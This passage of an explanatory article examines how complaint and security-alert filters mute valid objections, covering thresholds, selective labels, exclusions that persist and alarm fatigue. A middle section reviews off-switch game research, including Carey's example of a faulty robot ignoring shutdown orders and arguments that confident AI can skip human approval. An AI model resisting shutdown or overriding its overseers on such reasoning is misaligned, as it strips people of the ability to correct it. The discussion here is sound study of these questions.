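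A rough estimate is still better than none. Suppose the average wrongly refused claim is worth $200 and a review costs $3. Missing a valid objection then costs the customer $200, as much as about 67 reviews. At that ratio, the insurer's present setting is better than both the loose and the strict one. But an objection can also reveal a fault that affects people who never complained. If the date fault had cost 20 other customers $200 each, the first objection to expose it would be worth $4,200 including the objector's own claim, or as much as 1,400 reviews. The hundredth objection about the same fault would reveal nothing new, although the customer would still be owed $200.

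### Budgets, targets and guarantees

Many organisations set the threshold according to how many alerts their staff can read. The best-documented example is U.S. Bank, which capped the alerts from its money-laundering detection software from at least 2009 until 2014, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), an enforcement document from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. The caps allowed the bank to employ fewer investigators. In 2012 it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

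The bank knew its alert thresholds were screening out suspicious transactions. Until April 2012, its staff investigated samples of transactions that had fallen just below the thresholds. In November 2011 they concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, which a bank must file with the authorities. By the cost rule, muting a case with a 50% chance of being reportable makes sense only if missing it is no worse than doing one needless review. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead. A later review, which mostly covered six-month periods, led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity.

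FinCEN also penalised a bank official whom subordinates and regulators had warned about the caps. A complaints team may have no regulator to order such a review, so the valid complaints it misses could stay hidden for longer. The bank's figures show that an organisation can have good evidence that its threshold is too high and still keep it there to save staff time. They don't measure crime, since a suspicious transaction may be innocent, and they don't indicate how many valid complaints a capped pipeline would miss.

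A budget keeps the number of alerts within what staff have time to read. But if a bad update tripled the insurer's valid objections, the budget would stay the same and staff would still read the same number of alerts. The insurer should keep checking reports just below the cut-off, as U.S. Bank did until 2012, and treat a high share of valid objections among them as a reason to hire reviewers.

Other teams set a precision target, partly to keep reviewers from losing patience. Suppose the insurer requires 25% of its alerts to be valid. Of its four settings, only the strict threshold qualifies. The insurer then fixes half the faults in its claims system, and valid objections fall from 200 to 100 a month. The strict threshold catches 40 of them and still raises about 200 false alarms, so precision drops to 17%. To get back to 25%, the team has to raise the threshold again, and customers who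 still have valid objections become less likely to get a review because the insurer fixed the faults that affected others. An overall precision figure can also hide differences between groups, such as the patients, relatives and staff who ring a hospital helpline.

A team that worries most about missed objections can set a minimum recall and then choose the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms at that recall. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification. If the team picks a threshold that just catches 90% of a sample of known valid objections, it is about as likely to catch less than 90% of future valid objections as more. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, with a 5% limit on the error that mattered most. The true error rate exceeded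 the limit in about half of them.

Tong and colleagues' solution is to leave a safety margin. Applied to the insurer, it works like this:

1. Set aside *n* valid objections that played no part in training the filter.
2. Score them and sort the scores.
3. Put the threshold at the lowest score. The chance that true recall is below 90% is then at most 0.9 to the power *n*.
4. If *n* is large enough, move the threshold up to the second-lowest score or higher, as long as the chance of falling short stays below 5%.

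With 29 objections, the chance in step 3 is 4.7%, so 29 is the minimum for 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%. Once there are 46, the threshold can rise to the second-lowest score. The same confidence that recall is at least 98% requires at least 149 objections. That level of recall is in line with the security teams that aim to suppress less than 2% of real attacks.

When only one report in 500 is valid, the insurer would have to read about 14,500 randomly chosen reports to find 29 valid objections, which takes roughly 1,200 hours. It can't use only the objections that its present filter caught, because those all scored above the present threshold and would make recall look perfect. It would need to audit muted reports as well. The guarantee assumes that future objections resemble those in the sample, so it doesn't cover complaints about a new kind of fault.

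Setting a minimum recall also doesn't limit the workload. In the simple model with average scores two standard deviations apart, a recall of 95% would mean alerts on 36% of invalid reports. For the insurer, that would be about 36,000 false alarms a month. If it has only one reviewer, that person couldn't read every alert and would see fewer than 95% of the valid objections.

Separate thresholds for different kinds of harm deal with part of this problem. Microsoft suggests that customers who find errors in Azure AI Content Safety, which detects harmful content rather than complaints, try different severity thresholds for its harm categories. The cost rule can help set the thresholds. If missing a disputed claim is as bad as doing 67 reviews, the threshold is about 1.5%. If missing a complaint about delayed emergency care is as bad as doing 5,000, the threshold is 0.02%, a tenth of the insurer's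 base rate, so a reviewer should read almost every such complaint.

However, the software has to recognise a severe complaint before anyone reads it. A customer who writes "your chatbot told me to wait until morning" may not mention chest pain, and the pipeline would then apply the ordinary threshold. The insurer would probably do best to set a very low threshold for anything that might be severe, spend the rest of its review budget on the reports with the highest expected loss, and keep a small share for reports just below the cutoff.

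### How an assumed noise level discounts an objection

Even a well-chosen threshold filters out valid objections if the pipeline underestimates how likely an objection is to be valid. That likelihood depends partly on how often people object when nothing is wrong, and an organisation may assume this rate without measuring it.

Valid objections are less rare for some types of decision than among the insurer's reports as a whole. Suppose that, for one such type, the AI system refuses 10,000 claims and 100 of the refusals (1%) are faulty. If customers object to 30% of the faulty refusals and 2% of the 9,900 sound ones, they make 30 valid objections and 198 invalid ones. An objection therefore raises the chance that a refusal is faulty from 1% to about 13% (30 in 228).

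If the pipeline's designers assume that customers object to 10% of sound refusals, they expect 990 groundless objections, and the chance that any one objection is valid falls to 30 in 1,020, or 3%. If missing a fault is as bad as 20 needless reviews, the threshold for review is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. The pipeline therefore does not review an objection that it would have reviewed under the 2% assumption.

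The gap widens when more people object. If a second customer independently objects to the same suspected fault, the chance of a fault rises to 69% under the 2% assumption but only 8% under the 10% assumption. Reaching 69% under the 10% assumption takes five independent objections. Objections copied from one template aren't independent and should count for less, but a pipeline already set up to expect a lot of noise may require more objections than a rare fault can ever produce.

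The insurer can test the two figures by having reviewers check 200 randomly chosen objections of this type against the claim files. They would find about 26 valid ones if the 2% figure is right and about six if the 10% figure is right. The check would take about 17 hours.

### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a machine has to decide how much weight to give a person who wants to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

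*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. An AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it can tell, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking first is therefore worth 18 on average.

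Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always makes the right choice, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone because the human's decision provides information that the robot lacks.

People make mistakes, however, and this weakens the robot's reason to wait. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting, Δ:

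Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the value the robot expects from the action and σ² is its uncertainty about that value. E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission depends on whether the action is good, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if Δ is positive. If it is very sure of the action's value, or if the human's choices look nearly random, Δ turns negative and the robot ignores the off switch. Sometimes that is right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

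The terms correspond quite closely to the insurer's calculation. The 1% chance of a fault represents high confidence in the AI system, and the assumed rate of groundless objections represents the estimate of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality. It also describes the opposite danger, in which a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful, much like a pipeline that sends every report to a person.

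Neth shows that a small rate of human error can remove the assistant's reason to ask. Suppose the assistant is fairly confident in the hotel and believes its value to Alice lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always correct. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Neth accepts that skipping the question can be rational given the assistant's starting beliefs. But the game was meant to keep people safe from a machine with mistaken goals, and the same reasoning could lead a machine with mistaken starting beliefs to override those people.

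This argument has less force against a complaints pipeline, because reviewers don't have to accept the objections they review. Neth makes a related distinction between deferring to Alice and hearing her answer before deciding. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than booking at once, but hearing her answer is never worse than not hearing it if it costs nothing and the assistant reasons correctly. An alert similarly lets the reviewer open the claim file before deciding whether to accept the objection. A high rate of groundless objections therefore justifies muting alerts only if reviews cost too much, and the cost rule covers that case.

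A review also helps when neither side has all the facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files and only the user knows which operating system the computer runs. The assistant knows whether the code is for the old system or the new one. If it always waits for permission, the average payoff is 1. If it runs code for the old system without asking, because a mistake with that code does little harm, and asks only about code for the new system, the average payoff is 1.75. Even with a perfectly rational user, it is sometimes better for the assistant not to defer. But if either side could tell the other everything it knew, it could safely leave the decision to the other. At the insurer, the customer knows the date of the appointment and the claim file contains the receipt. A reviewer who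 looks at both can find the fault that neither the customer nor the AI system has identified.

### When the machine's picture of people is wrong

The off-switch game takes the robot's estimate of human error as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that has to learn what a person wants from a series of orders, using assumptions that may be wrong. If the assumptions are correct, a robot that works out the person's aims does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. It does better if the person makes mistakes, but it has to disobey sometimes to gain that advantage.

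Milli and colleagues compared two ways for a robot to learn from a person's orders. A Bayesian robot combines each order with its prior beliefs. If it wrongly assumes that the person is careless, it gives the orders less weight and may act differently, just as the insurer's pipeline discounts objections when its noise estimate is too high. A maximum-likelihood robot has no prior beliefs and picks the aims that best explain the orders. They prove that a wrong estimate of the person's carelessness doesn't change what this second robot does, as long as the person's errors follow the assumed pattern.

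A comparable rule for the insurer would consider only whether an objection is more likely when a refusal is faulty than when it is sound. Objections pass that test whether 2% or 10% of sound refusals draw them, since 30% of faulty ones do. This would be a terrible rule for deciding who gets paid, because it ignores how rare faults are. It is more reasonable for deciding which objections deserve a brief look, if the insurer can afford the reviews.

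Milli and colleagues also found that when a robot's model left out something that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant details, the robot obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. A filter with no information about date formats has a similar problem to the first robot. It can't connect "I was NOT late" with a misread receipt, so it can only attribute the objection to the customer being wrong.

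They also propose a test for this problem. The robot obeys a set number of orders, ten in their simulation, and records how often it would have followed a person's first order on its own. A robot with a sound model should nearly always follow a first order. If the robot often would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it continues to obey. This improved results when information was missing and did no harm otherwise. The insurer could test each new version of its claims system in a similar way. Reviewers would read every objection to the first few hundred refusals and note which ones the filter would have muted. If they upheld several of those, the insurer would know the filter wasn't ready to mute anything.

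Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, doubts that a faulty system can be trusted to judge when to listen to humans. In Carey's example, a robot has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that reverses part of its goal. The faulty robot may ignore a shutdown order because it calculates that continuing is better, and the possible loss is so large that the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. Adding a separate, fixed rule that makes the robot obey shutdown orders raises the expected value to 0.9. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids relying on the robot's uncertainty, by giving it a small set of goals that include keeping the off switch working.

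Fixed rules have drawbacks too. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions of this general kind can greatly reduce an AI system's performance, and that the case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown needs more evidence. The burden is much easier to estimate for a complaints pipeline, since a rule that sends certain objections to a person regardless of score takes five minutes of review per objection.

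Carey also found that the fixed rule fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which a person could press the button. A similar failure can happen unintentionally in a pipeline. If the insurer promises a human review of every objection about emergency care, but an abuse filter rejects the message first or a classifier labels it "general feedback", the rule never applies.

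## Updating filters from dismissed alerts

Reviewers dismiss most of the alerts they open, and the organisation uses those decisions to adjust the filter so that it lets through fewer similar alerts. But reviewers see only what the filter lets through, so when it wrongly blocks an alert, they don't see the evidence that could correct the mistake.

At the travel insurer, the loop could run like this:

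1. A reviewer opens a complaint about the 30-day filing deadline, finds that the customer really did file late and dismisses the alert.
2. The pipeline stores the dismissal as a label, which is a recorded answer for training the filter.
3. After enough dismissals, the retrained filter gives similar complaints lower scores. Alternatively, someone on the staff adds an exclusion, a standing instruction not to raise alerts of that kind.
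4. The pipeline mutes the next deadline complaints, including the one from the customer with the American receipt.
5. Nobody reads the muted complaints, so none of them can get the label "valid".
6. The insurer retrains the filter on labels that include no valid deadline complaints, and the scores fall further.

The loop can start even if reviewers were right to dismiss every alert in the first step, because valid complaints may be so rare that reviewers happen to see none before the muting begins.

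### Products that learn from dismissals

Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts security alerts, including emails that employees have reported as suspicious. If the agent judges a report to be a false alarm, it closes the case. An analyst who disagrees can change the verdict, explain why and choose to teach the agent. The software then turns the explanation into a stored lesson, which the agent uses as evidence when similar emails arrive. The software also checks new lessons for conflicts with earlier feedback, which keeps the lessons consistent but could make a wrong early lesson harder to correct.

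Most of the labels in such a system will be dismissals. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* cites Microsoft's estimate that 90% of the emails people report as phishing are harmless. The agent leaves the cases it considers real threats open for an analyst, but somebody has to look through the closed cases to find any it closed wrongly.

A single dismissal can affect many later alerts. Splunk's *Reduce False Alerts* describes a tool that compares new alerts with those that analysts have tagged as false positives. In a demonstration with artificial data, an analyst tagged one alert, and over the following days the software flagged as false positives 37 of the 49 alerts in the same category. The flagged alerts stay visible, which is a sensible safeguard. However, the software learns only when analysts add tags, not when they remove them, so an analyst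 who withdraws a mistaken tag has to remove by hand all the flags that followed from it.

The security company Sophos uses a system that predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) explains that Sophos labels an alert benign as soon as an analyst decides not to investigate it. For each category of alert, the system calculates the share that analysts investigated over the past day, week and 30 days, and a classifier uses those rates to score new alerts. In six months the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%, which is reliable only if the closed alerts were labelled correctly.

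Dismissals drop out of the time windows after 30 days, but this may not fully protect against outdated ones. A category that nobody has reviewed in that time gets the same investigation rate as one in which analysts dismissed everything. Suppose the system closes every alert in a category for 30 days. If its own closures count as decisions, the investigation rate is zero. If only analysts' decisions count, there are none to average, and the system also sets the rate to zero. The classifier's other inputs, such as the number of recent alerts and how many have been resolved, may help to separate the two cases. Turcotte and colleagues mention that starting from a prior estimate would be more principled than using zero. For the insurer, that would mean treating an unreviewed category as unknown.

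### The selective labels problem

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. An algorithm trained or tested on the known outcomes therefore uses only the defendants judges released, and they may differ from those who were jailed. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors select only some patients for the definitive test.

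The closest parallel to complaints is a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome of a call is known only if a screener accepts it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this situation, and nearly every method it tested did worse when the training data lacked outcomes for the rejected calls. The exception was a model that only predicted the screeners' decisions, because every decision was recorded. The insurer could be misled in the same way, because a filter can predict very accurately which complaints reviewers will dismiss even if the dismissals are wrong.

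A court's records have no outcome for a jailed defendant. The insurer's records are worse because the standard entry for muted complaints, "resolved, no action needed", puts a false label where the outcome is unknown.

Such false labels make it harder to replace the filter. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the old one. Suppose a new filter would catch 40 of the 50 valid objections that the current one misses each month. If the insurer tests it on past records, those successes will count as 40 extra false alarms, and the managers may well reject the better filter.

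### How many dismissals justify muting a category

Suppose 2,500 customers a month dispute the filing deadline and 25 of them (1%) are right. If reviewers read *n* of these complaints at random, the chance that all *n* are invalid is 0.99 to the power *n*.

| Complaints reviewed | Chance that all are invalid |
|---|---|
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 300 | 5% |

A rule that mutes any category after 50 straight dismissals would therefore have about a 60% chance of muting this one after its first 50 reviews. If the insurer had 40 categories like it, the rule would mute about 24 of them at that point. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one valid objection in five, perhaps because they are tired, the chance of muting each category rises to 67%.

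The number of dismissals needed before muting a category depends on how bad it is to miss a valid objection. If one missed objection is as bad as 67 needless reviews, as estimated earlier, muting makes sense only when less than about 1.5% of the category's complaints are valid. Fifty straight dismissals are weak evidence of that, since even a category with 5% valid complaints would produce such a run about 8% of the time. The insurer would need about 200 straight dismissals to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.5%.

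By that standard, muting the deadline disputes would be right, because only 1% of them are valid. But the first objection to expose the date fault could be worth far more than the customer's own claim, and the insurer loses the chance to find that objection once it mutes the whole category. A better policy would be to read some of these complaints, but not all.

### Accuracy can rise while recall falls

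In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tested what happens when an AI agent learns from analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate security alerts. Using alerts from a large company's security team, they had the agent learn from 100 alerts of each type and then sort 150 later ones. Two existing methods, GEPA and ACE, revised the agent's instructions to make its decisions more accurate. The researchers' own method, REFINE, accepted new instructions only if the agent still caught every real threat among the 100 earlier alerts.

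The table gives the agent's recall on the later alerts, averaged over three runs for each method.

| Type of alert | Real threats among the 150 | No learning | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 97.7% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 77.3% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 80.7% |
| Access to stored credentials | 19 | 82.7% | 49.0% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

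GEPA and ACE improved accuracy over the untrained agent in all eight comparisons but lowered recall in six. A team that judged the updates by accuracy alone would have approved all eight.

REFINE's better recall came with more false alarms. Among the alerts about stored credentials, it left analysts with about 69 of a possible 131 false alarms, while GEPA left about nine but also closed about ten of the 19 real threats. REFINE had perfect recall on past alerts, but it later missed almost a fifth of the threats from suspicious programs.

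This test used the analysts' conclusions as the correct answers, so any mistakes they made affect the scores. It also covered only one round of learning from alerts that people had already judged, so it shows how much an update can reduce recall before the feedback loop has removed any labels.

Filters may be most likely to dismiss threats of an unfamiliar kind. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of the false alarms it was given, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it a real attack. The researchers trained another model on examples, after which it wrongly closed 11% of alerts about familiar attacks and 36% of those about types left out of its training. They then tried six times to improve it with reinforcement learning, and every attempt raised both error rates, to 14–34% and 43–86%. If complaint filters behave similarly,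 tuning will do the most harm to objections about new faults.

### Nine years of exclusions in security rules

People who write exclusions by hand may leave a record that others can study. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) follows nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. Each rule describes a suspicious pattern in computer logs. If harmless software keeps matching the pattern, a maintainer can add an exclusion for it. For example, one rule raises an alert when a program accesses the Windows process that attackers target to steal passwords. In November 2021 a maintainer added the program taskhostw.exe to the rule's exclusions, which stopped the rule's alerts about it.

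Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote software to compare each version of a rule with the next. It counted a revision as adding exceptions if the set of exceptions grew and the rule didn't start to detect anything new. Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended up with more exceptions than they started with and 37 with fewer.

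In 31% of the additions, the maintainer only added an entry to an existing list, so a count of the lists would have missed these additions. The insurer could make the same mistake if it reported "12 exclusions in force" every month while the number of phrases in those 12 kept growing.

Most exclusions stayed in place. The researchers could measure the duration of 1,584 of them, and used a standard method that accounts for exclusions too recent to have a full three-year history.

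| Time since the exclusion was added | Share still in force |
|---|---|
| One month | 96.6% |
| Six months | 93.3% |
| One year | 89.9% |
| Three years | 86.7% |

About half of the removals happened within six months and three quarters within a year. Maintainers removed almost no exclusions after about two years. Some apparent removals changed nothing. One rule gained 27 exclusions, and at the end 24 were still in force and the other three had only been respelled.

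The researchers also checked whether maintainers were quicker to remove exclusions from a rule with no backup, meaning the only rule in the collection for a particular attack technique. They found no sign of this (p = 0.49). Of the 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 86% of the 1,268 on rules with a backup. However, only eight of the 71 had been removed, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, these figures give little reason to think that maintainers pay special attention to the riskier exclusions.

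Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions survive because analysts usually review a rule when it raises an alert. An exclusion stops the alert that would have prompted someone to reconsider it. The rule still raises other alerts and appears to work normally. Adding an exclusion is also easier than removing one, because whoever removes it has to find out why it was added and whether that reason still applies.

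They offer this as an explanation that fits the data, and acknowledge that they didn't measure it. A more innocent explanation also fits. If most exclusions were correct and the harmless software is still in use, maintainers would have no reason to remove the exclusions, and the few mistakes would tend to be found early. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no data on what the excluded programs were doing on real computers.

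The evidence also comes from a single repository, SigmaHQ, whose volunteers and professionals write rules for many organisations instead of tuning a system for one. The lead researcher alone checked the counting software against 120 revisions and couldn't decide 27 of them. Among the clear cases that the software had counted as added exclusions, the researcher agreed with 83%. The known blind spots mostly make the ratio of additions to removals too low, so the imbalance is probably real.

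The evidence also comes from security rules rather than complaints. Unlike a log entry, a customer whose complaint is filtered out can write again or go to an ombudsman, which may prompt the company to reconsider the exclusion. But anyone can inspect SigmaHQ's exclusions, while usually no one outside a company sees its complaint filter. The ratio of 5.4 to 1 shouldn't be applied to complaints, but the proposed mechanism could easily operate there, since filtering out a complaint doesn't by itself prompt a review either.

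### When an exclusion is reasonable

Many exclusions are good decisions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security team where 49% of alerts correctly matched a rule but had an ordinary business explanation. A maintainer with a noisy rule usually can't remove the harmless software, and often can't rewrite the rule because the log contains nothing that separates harmless activity from an attack. Deleting the rule would lose all its alerts. Excluding one named program is then the most precise option, and the researchers don't criticise maintainers for choosing it.

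Some methods also try to mute only what is common. In *Effective Noise Reduction in NDR Systems*, Homayoun, Haraldsdóttir and colleagues (2024) studied about 59,000 alerts from one customer of a Danish security company. They used software to find combinations of details, such as the source address and the hour of the day, that appeared in a large share of the alerts of one type. The software then proposed rules to mute alerts with those combinations. Every rule had to name at least one address so that it wouldn't be too broad. When a combination had to appear in at least 70% of the alerts of a type, the rules muted more than 40% of all alerts. They worked about as well on the following month's alerts, and alerts that matched no common pattern still reached an analyst.

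This protects some rare alerts, but a rule applies regardless of any detail it doesn't include. If the insurer muted the common combination "disputes deadline, filed online", it would also mute the alert for the customer with the American receipt, whose complaint has both features as well as a rare one. A narrower exclusion would avoid this. If the complaint form asks for the appointment date, the insurer can mute a deadline dispute only when the customer's own answer confirms the claim was late. The customer who answered "3 April" and filed on 20 April would then get a review.

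Frequent complaints can also be the most important ones. If an update caused the insurer's AI system to refuse every dental claim, complaints about dental refusals would soon be very common. Homayoun and colleagues warn that frequent alerts may indicate a persistent, critical problem, and recommend combining frequency with expert judgement. Their study measured how many alerts the rules muted, but not how many of those were real threats.

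### Comparing the remedies

An exclusion with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. Suppose the insurer adds ten exclusions a month. If they lasted as long as SigmaHQ's, about 320 of the 360 added over three years would still be in force. If each expired after six months, at most 60 would be in force, with ten to reconsider every month. Reading 50 complaints for each of the ten would take about 42 hours a month, but if 1% of the complaints were valid, the reviewers would find no valid ones 60% of the time and would probably renew the exclusion. Reading 200 for each would take 167 hours a month, as long as reading all the alerts from the insurer's current filter.

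It would therefore make sense to review the broadest exclusions first. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest a similar order for security rules, starting with exclusions that cover a lot and that an attacker could easily exploit. They also recommend expiry or review dates but didn't test them. The insurer should let exclusions lapse when it updates its AI system too, because dismissals of complaints about the old version are poor evidence about the new one.

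Whatever the expiry date, complaints have to go back to reviewers once the old labels expire. Deleting the labels isn't enough if the software then treats a category without labels as harmless, as the Sophos system might. Other old rules can also prevent review. For example, Microsoft's agent skips alerts that a tuning rule has already resolved, so customers have to switch off any such rule for the alerts they want it to check.

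Recording the reason for a filter and naming its owner takes almost no effort and makes a later review much easier. An entry might record that the claims manager muted deadline disputes in May after 200 straight dismissals, and will check them again when the date-reading software changes. But a written reason doesn't ensure that anybody acts on it. In October 2022 a SigmaHQ maintainer excluded everything in the Windows "Program Files" folder from one rule. According to a comment, organisations that use the rule should replace the folder with the specific programs they need. Three and a half years later, the exclusion in the public rule was unchanged. The owner needs a set date to review the filter, and someone has to take over when the owner leaves.

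Sending a small random share of muted complaints to reviewers is the only one of these remedies that supplies new labels continuously. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the usual statistical corrections for an unrepresentative sample assume every case had some chance of getting a label. That is rarely true when people find certain cases so obvious that they always decide them the same way. If the insurer mutes all deadline disputes, no correction can recover what reviewers would have found in them. Reviewing a random 5% gives every dispute some chance of getting a label.

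Reviewing 5% of the 2,500 monthly deadline disputes means reading 125 a month, which takes about ten hours. If 1% of the disputes are valid, the reviewers have a 72% chance of finding at least one valid complaint in the first month and a 98% chance within three months. When the insurer retrains its filter, it should count each reviewed dispute 20 times, since each represents 20 muted ones. Otherwise, the training data would contain too few deadline disputes compared with categories that reviewers read in full. The insurer should leave the unreviewed disputes unlabeled instead of marking them "resolved, no action needed".

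The insurer also has to decide what to do when a muted complaint turns out to be valid. In Chen and colleagues' design, staff check a sample of the alerts that the agent closed, and a single missed threat triggers a new round of learning. The agent relearns its rules from the latest records instead of adding to the old ones, so outdated decisions don't accumulate. This works only if those records exclude the agent's own closures, or at least mark them as unchecked. The insurer should suspend the exclusion after one valid complaint until somebody has found out why the AI system was wrong.

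Separate approval addresses a conflict of interest that the other remedies don't. The team that runs the claims system looks better when fewer complaints about it reach a reviewer. Microsoft's product partly separates the roles. Analysts with the same permissions as the agent can teach it, and only a security administrator can reject their feedback, but nobody else has to approve it. The insurer should require approval from someone in complaints or compliance who doesn't answer to the claims team before any complaints about the AI system are muted.

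This rule has to cover every complaint that disputes an AI decision, whether or not the customer mentions AI. The customer with the American receipt mentioned a robot, but the classifier filed the message under "disputes deadline". If separate approval applied only to a category called "complaints about AI", the claims team could mute all the deadline disputes without asking anyone.

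## Keeping human reviewers responsive

An exclusion removes complaints before anyone reads them, but a reviewer can also open a valid objection and wrongly dismiss it. People who handle many groundless alerts may start to respond more slowly or less carefully, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. In a complaints pipeline, a wrong dismissal harms the customer and also trains the filter to mute similar complaints.

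Managers sometimes cite alarm fatigue as a reason to raise the alert threshold. That makes sense only if shorter queues improve reviewers' judgement enough to make up for the valid objections that the higher threshold filters out. Hospitals have counted alarms for years, but far fewer studies measure how the number of alarms affects people's responses.

### How many alarms staff receive

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 77 monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six important heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. True alarms often needed no action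 either. In 93% of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, the episode ended too soon to need treatment.

Newer counts are similar. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The two larger departments averaged one alarm every 30 seconds, and about 85% of alarms across all three were for technical problems such as a loose sensor. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) cites estimates that 72% to 99% of monitor alarms in intensive care need no action.

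Security teams also receive far more alerts than they can investigate thoroughly. The Sophos system closes most alerts automatically, but it still left about 6,600 a day.

These figures measure how many alarms people are exposed to, but not whether people stop paying attention to them. Drew and colleagues describe a hospital patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, though a single case can't establish how often this happens.

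### What a high override rate means

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies and excessive doses, and doctors override most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In the studies that checked, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. This range is wide partly because the warnings differed and partly because each study set its own criteria.

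One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, compared several types of warning for outpatients. These are some of its results:

| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate. But out of 1,000 warnings of each type, they would have wrongly overridden about 62 allergy warnings and 686 kidney warnings. The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of whether people are ignoring good warnings.

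The travel insurer has the same problem with its dismissal rate. Its filter raises 2,000 alerts a month, of which 150 are valid, so perfect reviewers would dismiss 92.5% of the alerts. A 95% dismissal rate would look almost the same on a chart, but reviewers would then uphold only 100 alerts and miss at least a third of the valid ones.

A high override rate can also come from a badly designed alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined the Mayo Clinic's electronic records, which interrupted staff with 3.7 million alerts in six months. Of about 1,500 types of alert, 11 accounted for nearly half of the overrides. One of these prompted nurses to arrange an assessment for patients with suicidal thoughts, and nurses took no action on 98% of these alerts. The software triggered the alert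 using diagnoses such as depression from a patient's general list of problems rather than the reason for admission, and the alert gave nurses no way to act on it directly.

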